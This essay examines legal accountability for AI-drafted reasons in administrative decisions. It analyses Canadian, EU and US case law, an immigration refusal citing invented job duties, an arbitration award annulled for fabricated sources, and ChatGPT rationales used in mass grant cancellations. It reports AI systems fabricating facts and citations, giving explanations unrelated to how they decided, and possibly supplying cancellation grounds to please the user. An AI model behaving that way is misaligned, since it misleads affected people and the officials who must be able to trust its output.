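# Accountability for AI-generated justifications in automated administrative decisions

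## Reasons, records and who can be held responsible

Public agencies decide large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives a disability benefit, a visa or a research grant. Insurers make similar decisions about which treatments a health plan will cover. A person who is refused usually gets a letter with reasons, meaning the grounds on which the decision-maker claims to have decided. Agencies and insurers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise the file, recommend the outcome and draft the letter. Some of the resulting reasons are unsupported justifications, which read well but have no basis in the file, the governing rule or the cited source. Most of the law that applies to them predates AI and was developed to deal with human officials who gave bad reasons. It is unclear how well that law fits a letter that no human thought through.

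### One letter, four faults

Take an invented case. A man with a spinal injury asks a public agency for twenty hours of home care a week and receives this:

> We have refused your request. Our assessor visited you on 3 March and saw you climb the stairs unaided. According to the Northfield Mobility Study (2021), people who can climb stairs do not need help with washing. Regulation 14 bars us from funding care for anyone who lives with a relative. You also sent in your form nine days late.

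Nobody visited the applicant on 3 March. The AI system fabricated that fact when it drafted the letter, and it also fabricated a source, the Northfield study. Different people can catch these two errors. The applicant knows at once that nobody came but cannot easily tell whether the study exists, while a clerk with a library catalogue can check that in minutes without opening the file. Regulation 14 does exist, but it does not bar the claim; it lets the agency subtract the hours of care that a relative actually provides. To catch this error, somebody has to read the regulation as well as confirm that it exists.

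The applicant's form was late, and the rules allow a refusal on that ground. But this agency routinely forgives lateness, and the official refused him because a scoring program had placed him below a cut-off. The stated reason, lateness, is therefore true and lawful but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't match what produced the decision. Anyone who checked it against the file and the rulebook would find nothing wrong, so they would need a record of how the decision was made to see the fault.

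### Why the law asks for reasons

The Supreme Court of Canada gave the fullest modern account of what reasons are for in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and in 2014 a federal registrar cancelled his citizenship certificate. The judges agreed with the court below that the registrar had acted unreasonably. They wrote that reasons help show the people affected that someone considered their arguments, and that they let a court see the rationale it has to review. Writing reasons also makes officials examine their own thinking, an effect the judges called the "discipline of reasons".

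An official who tries to write down why a claim fails will sometimes discover that it should succeed. An AI drafting tool puts this check at risk even when every sentence it produces is accurate, because an official who starts from a fluent, finished draft may never try to work out the reasons. Experiments are needed to determine how often officials who review such drafts notice errors.

Canadian courts look for justification, transparency and intelligibility. Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the decision to the person it affects, even if the outcome could have been justified in some other way. If an agency's letter fails to do this, the agency cannot defend itself with internal records the person never saw, and a court ordinarily may not write better reasons on its behalf. A decision is also at risk if the decision-maker fundamentally misunderstood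 the evidence, and relying on the imaginary visit of 3 March would surely count as such a misunderstanding.

Courts do not require reasons to be perfect. They read them together with the file, and overturn a decision only if the flaw is central. Some administrative decisions need no written reasons. The duty to give them tends to arise where the person had a right to take part, where there is an appeal, or where a refusal would seriously affect them. The harsher the consequences, the more the reasons must explain.

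In the European Union, the duty to give reasons has constitutional rank. *Article 41* of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to good administration, which includes a hearing before an adverse measure, access to one's file, and "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". By its terms, it binds the Union's own institutions, and newer EU statutes add rights to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Comparing several legal systems in *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) points out that the EU's Court of Justice treats inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was right in substance. Australian law is more specific about what the reasons must contain. When an Act requires written reasons, the decision-maker must state its findings on the facts that mattered and identify the evidence for each one.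 The home-care letter would fail that test on its second sentence, because there is no assessor's report to refer to.

### Grounds given at the time

American law starts from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Officers and directors of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, the federal markets regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud but refused to let those shares convert into stock of the new company on the same terms as other preferred shares. It based the refusal on court decisions about the duties of fiduciaries, people who manage property or affairs for others. The decisions were real, but they did not support the refusal. One concerned a scheme to defraud creditors, and two dealt with the special obligations of express trustees.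 The Commission had read too much into them, the same fault as in the Regulation 14 case but made by people.

Before the Court, the Commission offered a better argument, based on its own experience of reorganisations. The Court would not uphold the order on that basis. It held that a court must judge an administrative order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". An appeal court may uphold a lower court's correct result for a different reason, because it could have supplied that reason itself. But Congress had given this judgment to the Commission, so a court that supplied the reason would be doing the Commission's job.

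The officers gained little from their victory, because the Commission took the case back and reached the same result for reasons drawn from the statute and its own experience. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. The same can happen in Canada, where a court that rejects a decision will most often return it to the decision-maker, who may reach the same outcome again. The man with the spinal injury could win in court and then be refused again, with the late form as the only stated reason.

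*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows how strictly the rule treats after-the-fact reasons, which an agency gives to defend a decision but did not rely on when making it. In September 2017 the department ended DACA, a programme that offered protection from deportation to people who had arrived in the country as children. The only reason it gave was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, a new secretary issued a memorandum that repeated the original reason and added two more. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the added reasons. It held that an agency in this position may either elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision for new reasons, following whatever procedure that requires.

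The government objected that a fresh decision would be an empty formality, and Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented on this point, thought the rule should restrain only what lawyers argue in court. The majority replied that late reasons are a problem whoever gives them, because the public cannot respond when it matters and litigants have to chase a moving target. Language models have made this reply stronger. In 2018 a second set of reasons came from a cabinet secretary after several months. An agency with a language model can now produce a dozen persuasive sets within hours, none of which is evidence of why anyone refused the claim.

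The rule is less settled when only some of the reasons are bad. In a 2025 case on e-cigarettes, the Food and Drug Administration had failed to consider applicants' marketing plans and argued that considering them would have changed nothing. The Supreme Court acknowledged some tension between *Chenery* and the principle that courts overlook harmless errors but did not resolve it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025). As the article reports, a court may not need to send a case back when the error had no bearing on the decision, but an agency does not necessarily avoid this by showing that it would have reached the same result. The home-care letter raises the same unsettled question, because one true and lawful ground remains without the visit, the study and Regulation 14.

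If that ground was not the real one, courts call it a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Commerce Secretary had said he was responding to a routine Justice Department request for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal material indicated that his own department had gone to great lengths to elicit that request. "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," the majority wrote, as quoted in Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*.

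The Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on the census citizenship question was narrow. The Court conceded that agencies typically have unstated reasons alongside the stated ones, but here the *sole* stated reason seemed contrived (extract in LexisNexis, *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019). Justice Thomas objected in a separate opinion that the Court had never before struck down an action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason (Mondaq, *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*). So a person whose decision letter gives an accurate reason that played no part in the decision has little precedent to rely on, and will not succeed without internal documents.

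### Systems that score and systems that write

Two different kinds of software can leave a decision in this state. A scoring system takes fixed inputs, for example the answers on an assessment form, and returns a number or category, such as hours of care or a risk of fraud. A text-writing system, today nearly always a large language model, takes a request and any attached documents and produces prose by predicting which words are likely to follow.

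In 2016 Arkansas hired a software company to automate its assessment of disabled patients' needs with a scoring system. The program cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* recounts. The entry on the form was literally accurate. A programmer could have traced the cause of the cut through the arithmetic, but nobody could have offered that cause to the patient as a reason for giving less help.

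Systems that generate text have the opposite problem. They produce reasons easily, but those reasons may have no connection to anything. *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, by the administrative lawyer Cary Coglianese, describes how Google's Gemini gave users the results of two American football games on New Year's Day 2026 before either had begun, with Indiana beating Alabama and Georgia beating Ole Miss. Indiana did win, but Georgia lost. The correct result had no more basis than the wrong one, and the same is true of a sentence in a refusal letter that happens to match the file. Asking the model to explain its output does not solve the problem, because the reason it then generates may not be the one that drove the output. There is now experimental evidence of this.

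In practice the two kinds are used together, as in the home-care case, where a score determined the decision and a text generator wrote the justification. Language models also do the sorting themselves. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used one to pick out veterans' health contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated these as candidates for cancellation. They included contracts for critical safety equipment.

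Coglianese argues that much depends on whether anyone can validate the tool. If a narrow system repeats one task, an agency can compare its results with human decisions, and if the system proves better, deliberately refusing to use it could itself be arbitrary. A chatbot's opinion on a one-off policy question has no such track record, so the agency must do the analysis itself. Refusals of individual applications fall between these cases. An agency issues thousands of them and can measure an error rate, but a low error rate is not evidence that an assessor visited a particular man on 3 March.

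A fair objection is that human officials are opaque too. Courts have coped by reviewing officials' procedures rather than their thoughts. According to The Regulatory Review's article, human imperfection is unavoidable but the use of AI is not, and an oath of office, civil service and whistleblower protection, and freedom-of-information law all encourage staff to be candid but have no such effect on a program. The point about freedom-of-information law seems overstated, because an agency may have to disclose a prompt like any other document, though only if someone saved it.

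The decision record is therefore important. It covers the evidence, the rule applied, the system's outputs, and what the human reviewer saw and did. But a complete record can still be false. Brandes inserted 164 defects, one at a time, into copies of three invented records and ran a standard format check on them. The check caught every deleted required field but missed all the other defects, and it passed a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank. Real explanations can be nearly as empty. Of 25 statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content, 18 contained no free text on why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded it, with Brandes checking. It also comes from content moderation, where less is usually at stake than in a benefits office.

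### What can follow, and for whom

Brandes quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge, and the actor "may face consequences". Several forums might deal with a bad reason in a decision letter, and the consequences differ. On judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful and can set it aside, so that the agency has to decide again, but it usually awards no money. To get compensation, the applicant must bring a separate claim and prove a legal wrong and a loss that resulted from it. A contract penalty passes between a software supplier and its customer, and a regulator's fine normally goes to public funds, so the applicant receives neither. The agency may also discipline the official, possibly without the applicant finding out.

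Five parties might have to answer for an automated decision. The official who signed the letter is the most visible but often knows the least about the software. The agency is the usual target of judicial review, and courts hold it responsible even when a machine did much of the work. Coglianese quotes a decision from before the AI era under which ultimate responsibility "remains with the agency rather than the computer". In disputes about health coverage, the insurer takes the agency's place, and the patient's rights come from the plan and from insurance law. The fourth party is the vendor that builds or runs the system, and the fifth is perhaps a separate developer that trained the underlying model. The applicant has usually signed no contract with either company. The Regulatory Review's article notes that commercial licences often deny the government access to a tool's architecture and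 training data, so these companies may hold the information that would explain the error.

The AI system itself cannot be held legally responsible. A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company or an agency that the law allows to own property and owe duties. A program can do neither, so if a court ruled against one, there would be no assets to seize and nobody to obey the judgment.

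Immunity limits claims for money against the other candidates, especially in the United States. Sovereign immunity means that a court cannot order a government to pay damages unless the government has consented to the suit, normally by statute. The US federal government has consented broadly to suits for relief other than money, but much more narrowly to suits for damages, and it has excluded many claims over officials' discretionary choices. Official immunity protects individual decision-makers so that fear of personal ruin does not govern their decisions. Most American officials can be liable for damages only if they violated a clearly established right, and those who act as judges, including many agency adjudicators, have even more protection.

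Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, by contrast, people are entitled to have the Union make good any damage that its institutions or servants cause in performing their duties. The same article requires those institutions to give reasons for their decisions. A private insurer deciding claims under its own policies generally has neither kind of immunity, though other statutes may limit what a patient can recover.

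## Canada: an invented job description and an award built on invented sources

In late February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused Kémy Adé's application for permanent residence, saying her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate from the Sorbonne in the immunology of ageing, was working as a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. The refusal letter listed her duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting". She had never done such work and had not described it in her application, which she filed about a year earlier. The Toronto Star first reported the case in March, and Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application after AI reviewer claims mismatched job* (2026)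 relays its report at length.

A disclaimer at the foot of the letter disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing of the application. According to the disclaimer, an officer had verified all generated content and the department had not used generative AI "to make or recommend a decision". *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which haroldbasset posted on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the Star passage that reports these assurances. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal. Without the disclaimer, Adé would have had no clue to where the error came from.

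Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, concluded that the system had "hallucinated" the job description. The department replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it. Vukelic asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file. Accounts from March and April 2026 mention no new decision.

If AI had no influence on the decision, as the department replied, then a human officer looked at an immunologist's file and concluded that she built robot panels. With or without AI, the refusal depends on facts that are not in the file, which puts it at risk in court under *Vavilov*.

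### A ban with room in it

The reply also has to fit the policy of the department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament, has a 2025 reference number but is dated 12 February 2026, the same month as the refusal. According to the note, IRCC does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications". But the note also lists creating summaries among the department's uses of generative AI, and it announces IRCC Assistant (Beta), an internal chatbot for writing, editing, summarising and analysis. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2024) had stated the ban in identical words, when the department was only exploring generative AI for purposes such as research and policy development.

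One could read the ban as applying only to outside products. A November 2024 government answer to Parliament, on openparliament.ca (2024), limits the denial to "external" tools. One could also argue that a summary or a draft letter does not support a decision at all. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in the month of the refusal, comes close to this by classing creating summaries and producing documents as low-risk administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. That argument is convincing only if the officer also reads the file, because an officer who reads the summary instead is basing the decision on it.

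In the same strategy, IRCC promises to validate all AI-generated information used in its administrative processes "against reliable sources" and accepts that it "is responsible for everything AI does". There is therefore no real dispute about who is responsible for Adé's letter. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that IRCC has since repeated that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. The same outlet's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle* reports that IRCC has also confirmed using AI to generate summaries for officers.

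### How the duties could have got into the letter

The press reports include no explanation from IRCC of where the false duties came from, so their origin can only be inferred. Moving2Canada (2026), a website for newcomers, interpreted the Star's article to mean that the refusal referred to a different occupation code from the one in Adé's application. Canada classifies jobs by these codes, and an applicant's duties have to match the code she claims. If a person or program attached the wrong code early on, a language model describing the job could have produced plausible duties for an electrical panel builder without using her evidence.

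The duties may also belong to a real person. They are specific enough to have come from another applicant's reference letter, and a clerk or retrieval system could have put them into Adé's file by opening the wrong document, without fabricating anything. Or the model may have had the right documents and made up the duties while summarising them, as Vukelic suspects. Conceivably, the officer even refused her for some other reason and a drafting tool supplied this one afterwards. The stated reason would then be false and would also misrepresent why the officer refused her.

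Each of these routes to the error would need its own fix, but in every case an officer should have stopped the letter by comparing the draft with Adé's own description of her job. According to the disclaimer, an officer verified the generated content. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps the officer checked the letter against something that already contained the error, such as an AI summary of the file. A generated letter and a generated summary can agree and both be wrong, so it matters what the officer had on the screen, and Vukelic said he would "love to see what the officer saw".

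The officer may also have had little time. Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that internal IRCC figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary residence application. Adé had applied for permanent residence, where reviews may take longer, so the figure cannot explain her case. It does suggest that "verified by an officer" could mean only a brief check where volumes are high.

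### What the federal directive requires

Canada has had rules for this kind of system since 2019, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments. Under the 2023 text, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system. The assessment rates the system from I to IV by how serious and lasting its effects on people are likely to be. The department must also confirm that the data the system uses are relevant, accurate and up to date, document the system's decisions, and tell people how they can challenge the outcome. At the higher levels, it must also announce the automation in advance, leave the final decision to a human, and give anyone it refuses a meaningful explanation of how and why it decided. If a vendor owns the software, the government must keep the right to access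 and test it for an audit or a court case.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. One proposal that led to these changes, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, was that a senior official would approve and submit a summary of how each system meets the directive before it goes live.

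Whether the directive applies to a drafting aid depends on what the aid does. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers generative AI and systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. One of the guide's examples is a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility. Beta tests are also covered if their output contributes to decisions about real clients, so IRCC could not exempt its assistant by calling it a beta. The list of excluded activities includes drafting documents, but only as an example of actions that do not affect anyone's rights or interests.

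A tool that turns an officer's finished notes into a polite letter might therefore fall outside the directive, but one that reads the file and proposes the ground of refusal should fall inside it, because it assists the officer's judgment. IRCC's strategy treats summaries as clerical work, while the government's own guide treats a summary that an officer relies on for eligibility as part of an automated decision. It is unclear from the press reports whether Adé's officer had such a summary.

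Even a clear breach would give her nothing directly. The Treasury Board decides on the consequences, which fall on institutions and individuals within government.

### Reopening a refusal

The cheapest remedy available to Adé was reconsideration, which meant asking the department to review its own decision. The department agreed within about a month. The error was unusually easy to demonstrate because immunology is clearly unrelated to control circuits. An applicant whose decision letter slightly misdescribed her real duties would find it much harder to prove an error. Moving2Canada warns that reopening a file does not guarantee approval.

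The alternative is judicial review in the Federal Court. Powell (2026), in *Immigration Corner*, notes that the court can set aside a refusal based on facts that are not in the file. The deadlines are short, and the applicant first needs the court's permission, called leave, to bring the case. Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that this costly route is the only one left for most clients who are refused despite a complete application.

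Applicants now start with slightly more information. Since 26 May 2026, three months after Adé's refusal, IRCC has sent the deciding officer's note with most refusals of permanent residence, according to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*. IRCC may remove sensitive passages, but in a court case the judge can request the complete reasons. In a case like Adé's, the note could help show where the error arose. If the officer's note discussed immunology but the letter described robot panels, the error would have come from drafting the letter. If both mentioned the panels, it probably arose earlier.

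Neither remedy normally includes compensation, because both deal only with whether the decision should stand. Someone who could not work during the delay, or who paid a lawyer to point out an obvious mistake, would have to claim damages separately.

### Five authorities that nobody could find

In April 2026 a Quebec judge considered a private arbitration award that misstated the law, rather than the facts as Adé's letter had, by citing sources that did not exist. Although one party was a public health authority, the award was not an administrative decision, because the arbitrator's power came from an agreement between the parties.

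The Osman health centre had contracted with a Montreal health authority, now part of Santé Québec, to house adults in its care. The contracts dated from August 2019, and the first resident arrived in July 2022. Osman sought an estimated $1,225,000 for the period in between. Under the agreement, it had ninety days to give written notice of a dispute. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ, the association that represents such residences, sent the notice in August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

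The arbitrator cited one article, three court judgments and one earlier arbitration award to support his view that such a deadline was valid. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court reviewed each source in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). The article could not be found. The reference numbers of the three judgments led to other cases on unrelated subjects. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the earlier award did not exist. A real ruling with a similar number concerned a thirty-day limit set by the Labour Code, whereas the arbitrator had cited his source for a limit set by contract. These five sources were the only authorities he relied on. The other case references in his own award were in summaries of the parties' arguments.

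Santé Québec argued that without an expert witness the court could not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI, or even that the sources were missing. Sheehan disagreed, because the civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities and anyone could look up the reference numbers and see what they referred to. Invented sources have also appeared in American government funding notices.

### Why the award fell

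Sheehan could not annul the award just because its reasoning was bad, since errors of law are not on Quebec's closed list of grounds for annulling an arbitration award. He rejected the claimants' other argument, that the ninety-day deadline was contrary to public order. He pointed to a real precedent close to the arbitrator's conclusion, in which Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a contractual duty to give notice within 120 days.

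The list doesn't include the use of AI either, but it does include failure to follow the agreed procedure. Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator, here from ten names, are entitled to have that person make the decision. Like the judges in *Vavilov*, he treated writing the reasons as a test of the decision-maker's own thinking, and so as part of deciding. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only the arbitrator's own opinion. Researchers, clerks, translators and colleagues may help, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the writing. In this case, every authority was imaginary and central to the reasoning. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result.

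Fabricated citations are strong evidence that nobody checked the text, but weaker evidence about who made the decision. An arbitrator could make up his own mind after a hearing, ask a chatbot for supporting authorities and paste them in unread. That would be a serious failure of review, but the conclusion would still be his. A defender of the judgment could reply that someone who checks none of the chatbot's output cannot show which part of the reasoning is his own. This reply seems good when all the legal support was fabricated, as it was here, but it would be less convincing for an award with one false footnote among twenty sound ones.

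Under the judgment, before annulling an award, a court must weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the result. Sheehan accepted that the outcome might be different where the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. In this case, he thought a party could reasonably believe that proper checking would have led the arbitrator to reconsider, and that the breach had probably affected the result significantly. This is debatable, since a more careful search might have turned up the genuine precedent, though another arbitrator had decided the same question the other way.

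The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within sixty days and awarded legal costs. Osman did not win the $1,225,000 it claimed, and the new arbitrator may also find the claim late.

### How far the ruling reaches into government

Sheehan expressly left open what would happen under a different standard of review. He noted that, on judicial review, a court might uphold a reasonable decision despite a flaw in how the decision-maker produced it. Adé would have faced that kind of review, so she could not have won simply by citing the Quebec case.

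Santé Québec had relied on immigration cases in which the Federal Court rejected challenges to decisions that officers made with Chinook, an Excel-based IRCC tool that displays application data. According to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026), the tool also helps officers prepare reasons. Sheehan found that those cases did not help Santé Québec, because the evidence in them showed that the officer had made the decision. IRCC also maintains that Chinook contains no AI. An applicant therefore has to show more than the use of software. In court, Adé's best argument would have been the false duties, with the disclaimer about AI as supporting evidence.

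The judgment has prompted opposite advice. Blake (2026) supports the position in her title, *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, by pointing to risks that Sheehan listed, including that programmed logic is too rigid for decisions that call for discretion. This concern applies more to a scoring system than to a language model. A Toronto immigration lawyer quoted by Peoples Gazette made almost the opposite complaint, that the same prompt could produce a refusal or an acceptance.

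Paul Daly, who writes on administrative law, is more hopeful. In Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, he calls himself "increasingly bullish" about AI in public administration and argues that it could help officials give reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than they would manage alone. There is room for improvement. Cassandra Fultz, who also handles immigration cases, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals that call a trip inconsistent with a temporary stay without engaging with the evidence. A tool that prompted the officer to identify the document that led to that view might produce a better letter, and perhaps a better decision.

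Daly has also warned that a "lazy decision-maker" will let the AI decide, and he thinks that is what happened in Quebec. He suggests that tribunals could ban generative AI and enforce the ban with computers that cannot access it, or supply an internal system that marks the text it generates. Tribunals should also check what the parties submit. Canadian decision-makers may copy from a party's submissions, so a citation that a lawyer's chatbot invented could end up in a ruling whose author never used AI.

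### Asking for the prompts

In Administrative Law Matters, Daly also reads the judgment as suggesting that a court may be justified in setting aside the secrecy of deliberations when a decision contains fabricated sources or shows other signs of generative AI. The court could then require the decision-maker to explain how they used the tool, including the prompts they typed. The Quebec court did not order anyone to hand over prompts or rule on when it could.

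Prompts would nonetheless help show whether an arbitrator delegated the decision. An arbitrator who asks a chatbot whether a ninety-day deadline is valid has handed over the question, but may get much the same paragraphs as one who asks for authorities supporting the deadline. The finished awards would look the same.

One objection is that judges and arbitrators need to think in private, and a losing party could demand prompts just to search their deliberations for grounds to challenge the decision. Requiring visible signs of AI use first sensibly limits that risk. An arbitrator who has typed the dispute into a commercial chatbot also has a weak claim that the exchange is too confidential for a court to see. But the requirement means the rule would mostly catch careless people, because someone who removed the false citations and kept the machine's conclusion would leave no visible sign.

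A court also cannot obtain prompts that nobody saved. IRCC's guidance for refused applicants mentions the complete reasons and any passages removed from them, but not prompts or AI drafts. To learn what Adé's officer saw, her lawyer would need the summary, if there was one, the draft letter, and the prompts used to produce them.

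## United States: grants cancelled on ChatGPT's reasons and funding notices with false citations

The prompts did survive in an American dispute over humanities grants. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives, ended more than 1,400 grants in early April 2025. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used ChatGPT to help pick many of them and pasted its answers into spreadsheets. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled the mass cancellation unconstitutional. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs the procedure from the spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony.

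### How DOGE chose the grants

NEH normally awards a grant after outside experts review the application, staff make a recommendation and a council of private citizens advises the agency's chair. It rarely terminates one. Adam Wolfson, who has worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of terminations, and his examples involved grantees who had broken their grant terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant from the previous four years high, medium or low for its connection to these subjects, or marked it not applicable. In March two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the list. Both were in their twenties,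 and neither had previous experience in government or in awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then turned to the grants that NEH's staff had marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

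The question's wording favoured a yes, because nearly every humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture or history, and 120 characters leave little room to express doubt. ChatGPT returned a yes for a project to digitise old broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that it "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion by sharing valuable cultural heritage". A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes also got a yes, with "#DEI" at the end. A film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, got a yes with the rationale "The documentary explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights."

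The rationale about the Boston Pops is unsupported, since nothing about the recordings connects them with DEI in any ordinary sense. The one about Colfax is accurate, but it should not have been treated as a reason to cancel a grant. ChatGPT also assessed two projects for discussion among war veterans. It returned a yes for the one about Chinese American veterans and a no for the one in West Texas, explaining that the second "focuses on veterans".

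McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. This is plausible, but nobody tested it, for example by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a more neutral question.

Fox copied the answers into the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, under the heading "DEI Rationale". McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written them, but he could see that some were inadequate. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that grants should continue where the rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. McDonald had spotted the problem from the spreadsheet alone, before the letters went out, but he had no power to stop them.

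### The reasons the grantees received

DOGE wrote the termination letters and sent them from outside NEH's email system, signed with McDonald's typed name. The version that McMahon reproduced told grantees that NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and cited an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy. It also said that their grants failed to comply with the grant agreement, although nobody had checked whether they did. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The spreadsheets were a much more accurate record of why the grants ended.

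The grantees could not have discovered this from their letters. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. McMahon ordered the government to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more. Lawyers for the grantees questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. They also asked for sanctions over lost Signal messages, but McMahon refused because the grantees had not shown that the loss harmed their case.

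McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended solely because it thought they related to DEI. Some of these probably came from ratings by NEH's own staff, since the final lists combined those ratings with ChatGPT's answers. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, goes further than McMahon's opinion by treating ChatGPT's output as the basis for more than 1,400 terminations.

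### "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT"

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to identify the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon took the government to be blaming ChatGPT for any discrimination. She replied that lawyers caught filing invented citations could have blamed the chatbot too, but that most had accepted their punishment.

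She based her answer on what DOGE had done. It had selected the tool, written the question, decided that any relation to DEI would count against a grant, and used the tool's answers to justify cancellations. The government could not identify a case in which Fox read a DEI rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon held that when the government adopts AI classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

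Fox's testimony made this easier to accept. He agreed under oath that the Colfax film counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". Without his testimony, the opinion would be weaker where McMahon inferred from hundreds of rationales that ChatGPT had flagged grants solely because they concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. A model's explanations do not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the rationales are better evidence of what DOGE was willing to accept as grounds for ending a grant, and the grantees were challenging DOGE's conduct.

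### What the court decided, and what it left open

None of the holdings depends on a rule about AI. McMahon ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for views it associated with DEI and for their supposed connection with the Biden administration. McMahon also ruled that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to end, and that DOGE had no authority from Congress to end NEH grants, even if Fox had read every application.

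ChatGPT mattered mainly because it left written evidence of an unconstitutional motive, in hundreds of short sentences. Governments seldom write down such a motive, and Ascher calls evidence this direct extremely rare in constitutional litigation.

*When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a note by the law firm Sidley, advises companies to control who writes prompts, document real human review and expect that a court may obtain both prompts and outputs. The advice is sensible, but McMahon did not set a minimum standard of review. She treated the lack of review as proof that DOGE had adopted the answers. A conscientious reviewer who applied the same test would have spared the Boston Pops grant but still cancelled the one for the Colfax film, and that cancellation would still have been unconstitutional.

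She also did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute that governs how federal agencies must act and explain their decisions. Those claims would have tested most directly whether a chatbot's one-line answer can serve as an agency's reason. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear them, and the grantees could get the same relief on constitutional grounds. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, preserved its claims in case of an appeal or a change in the law.

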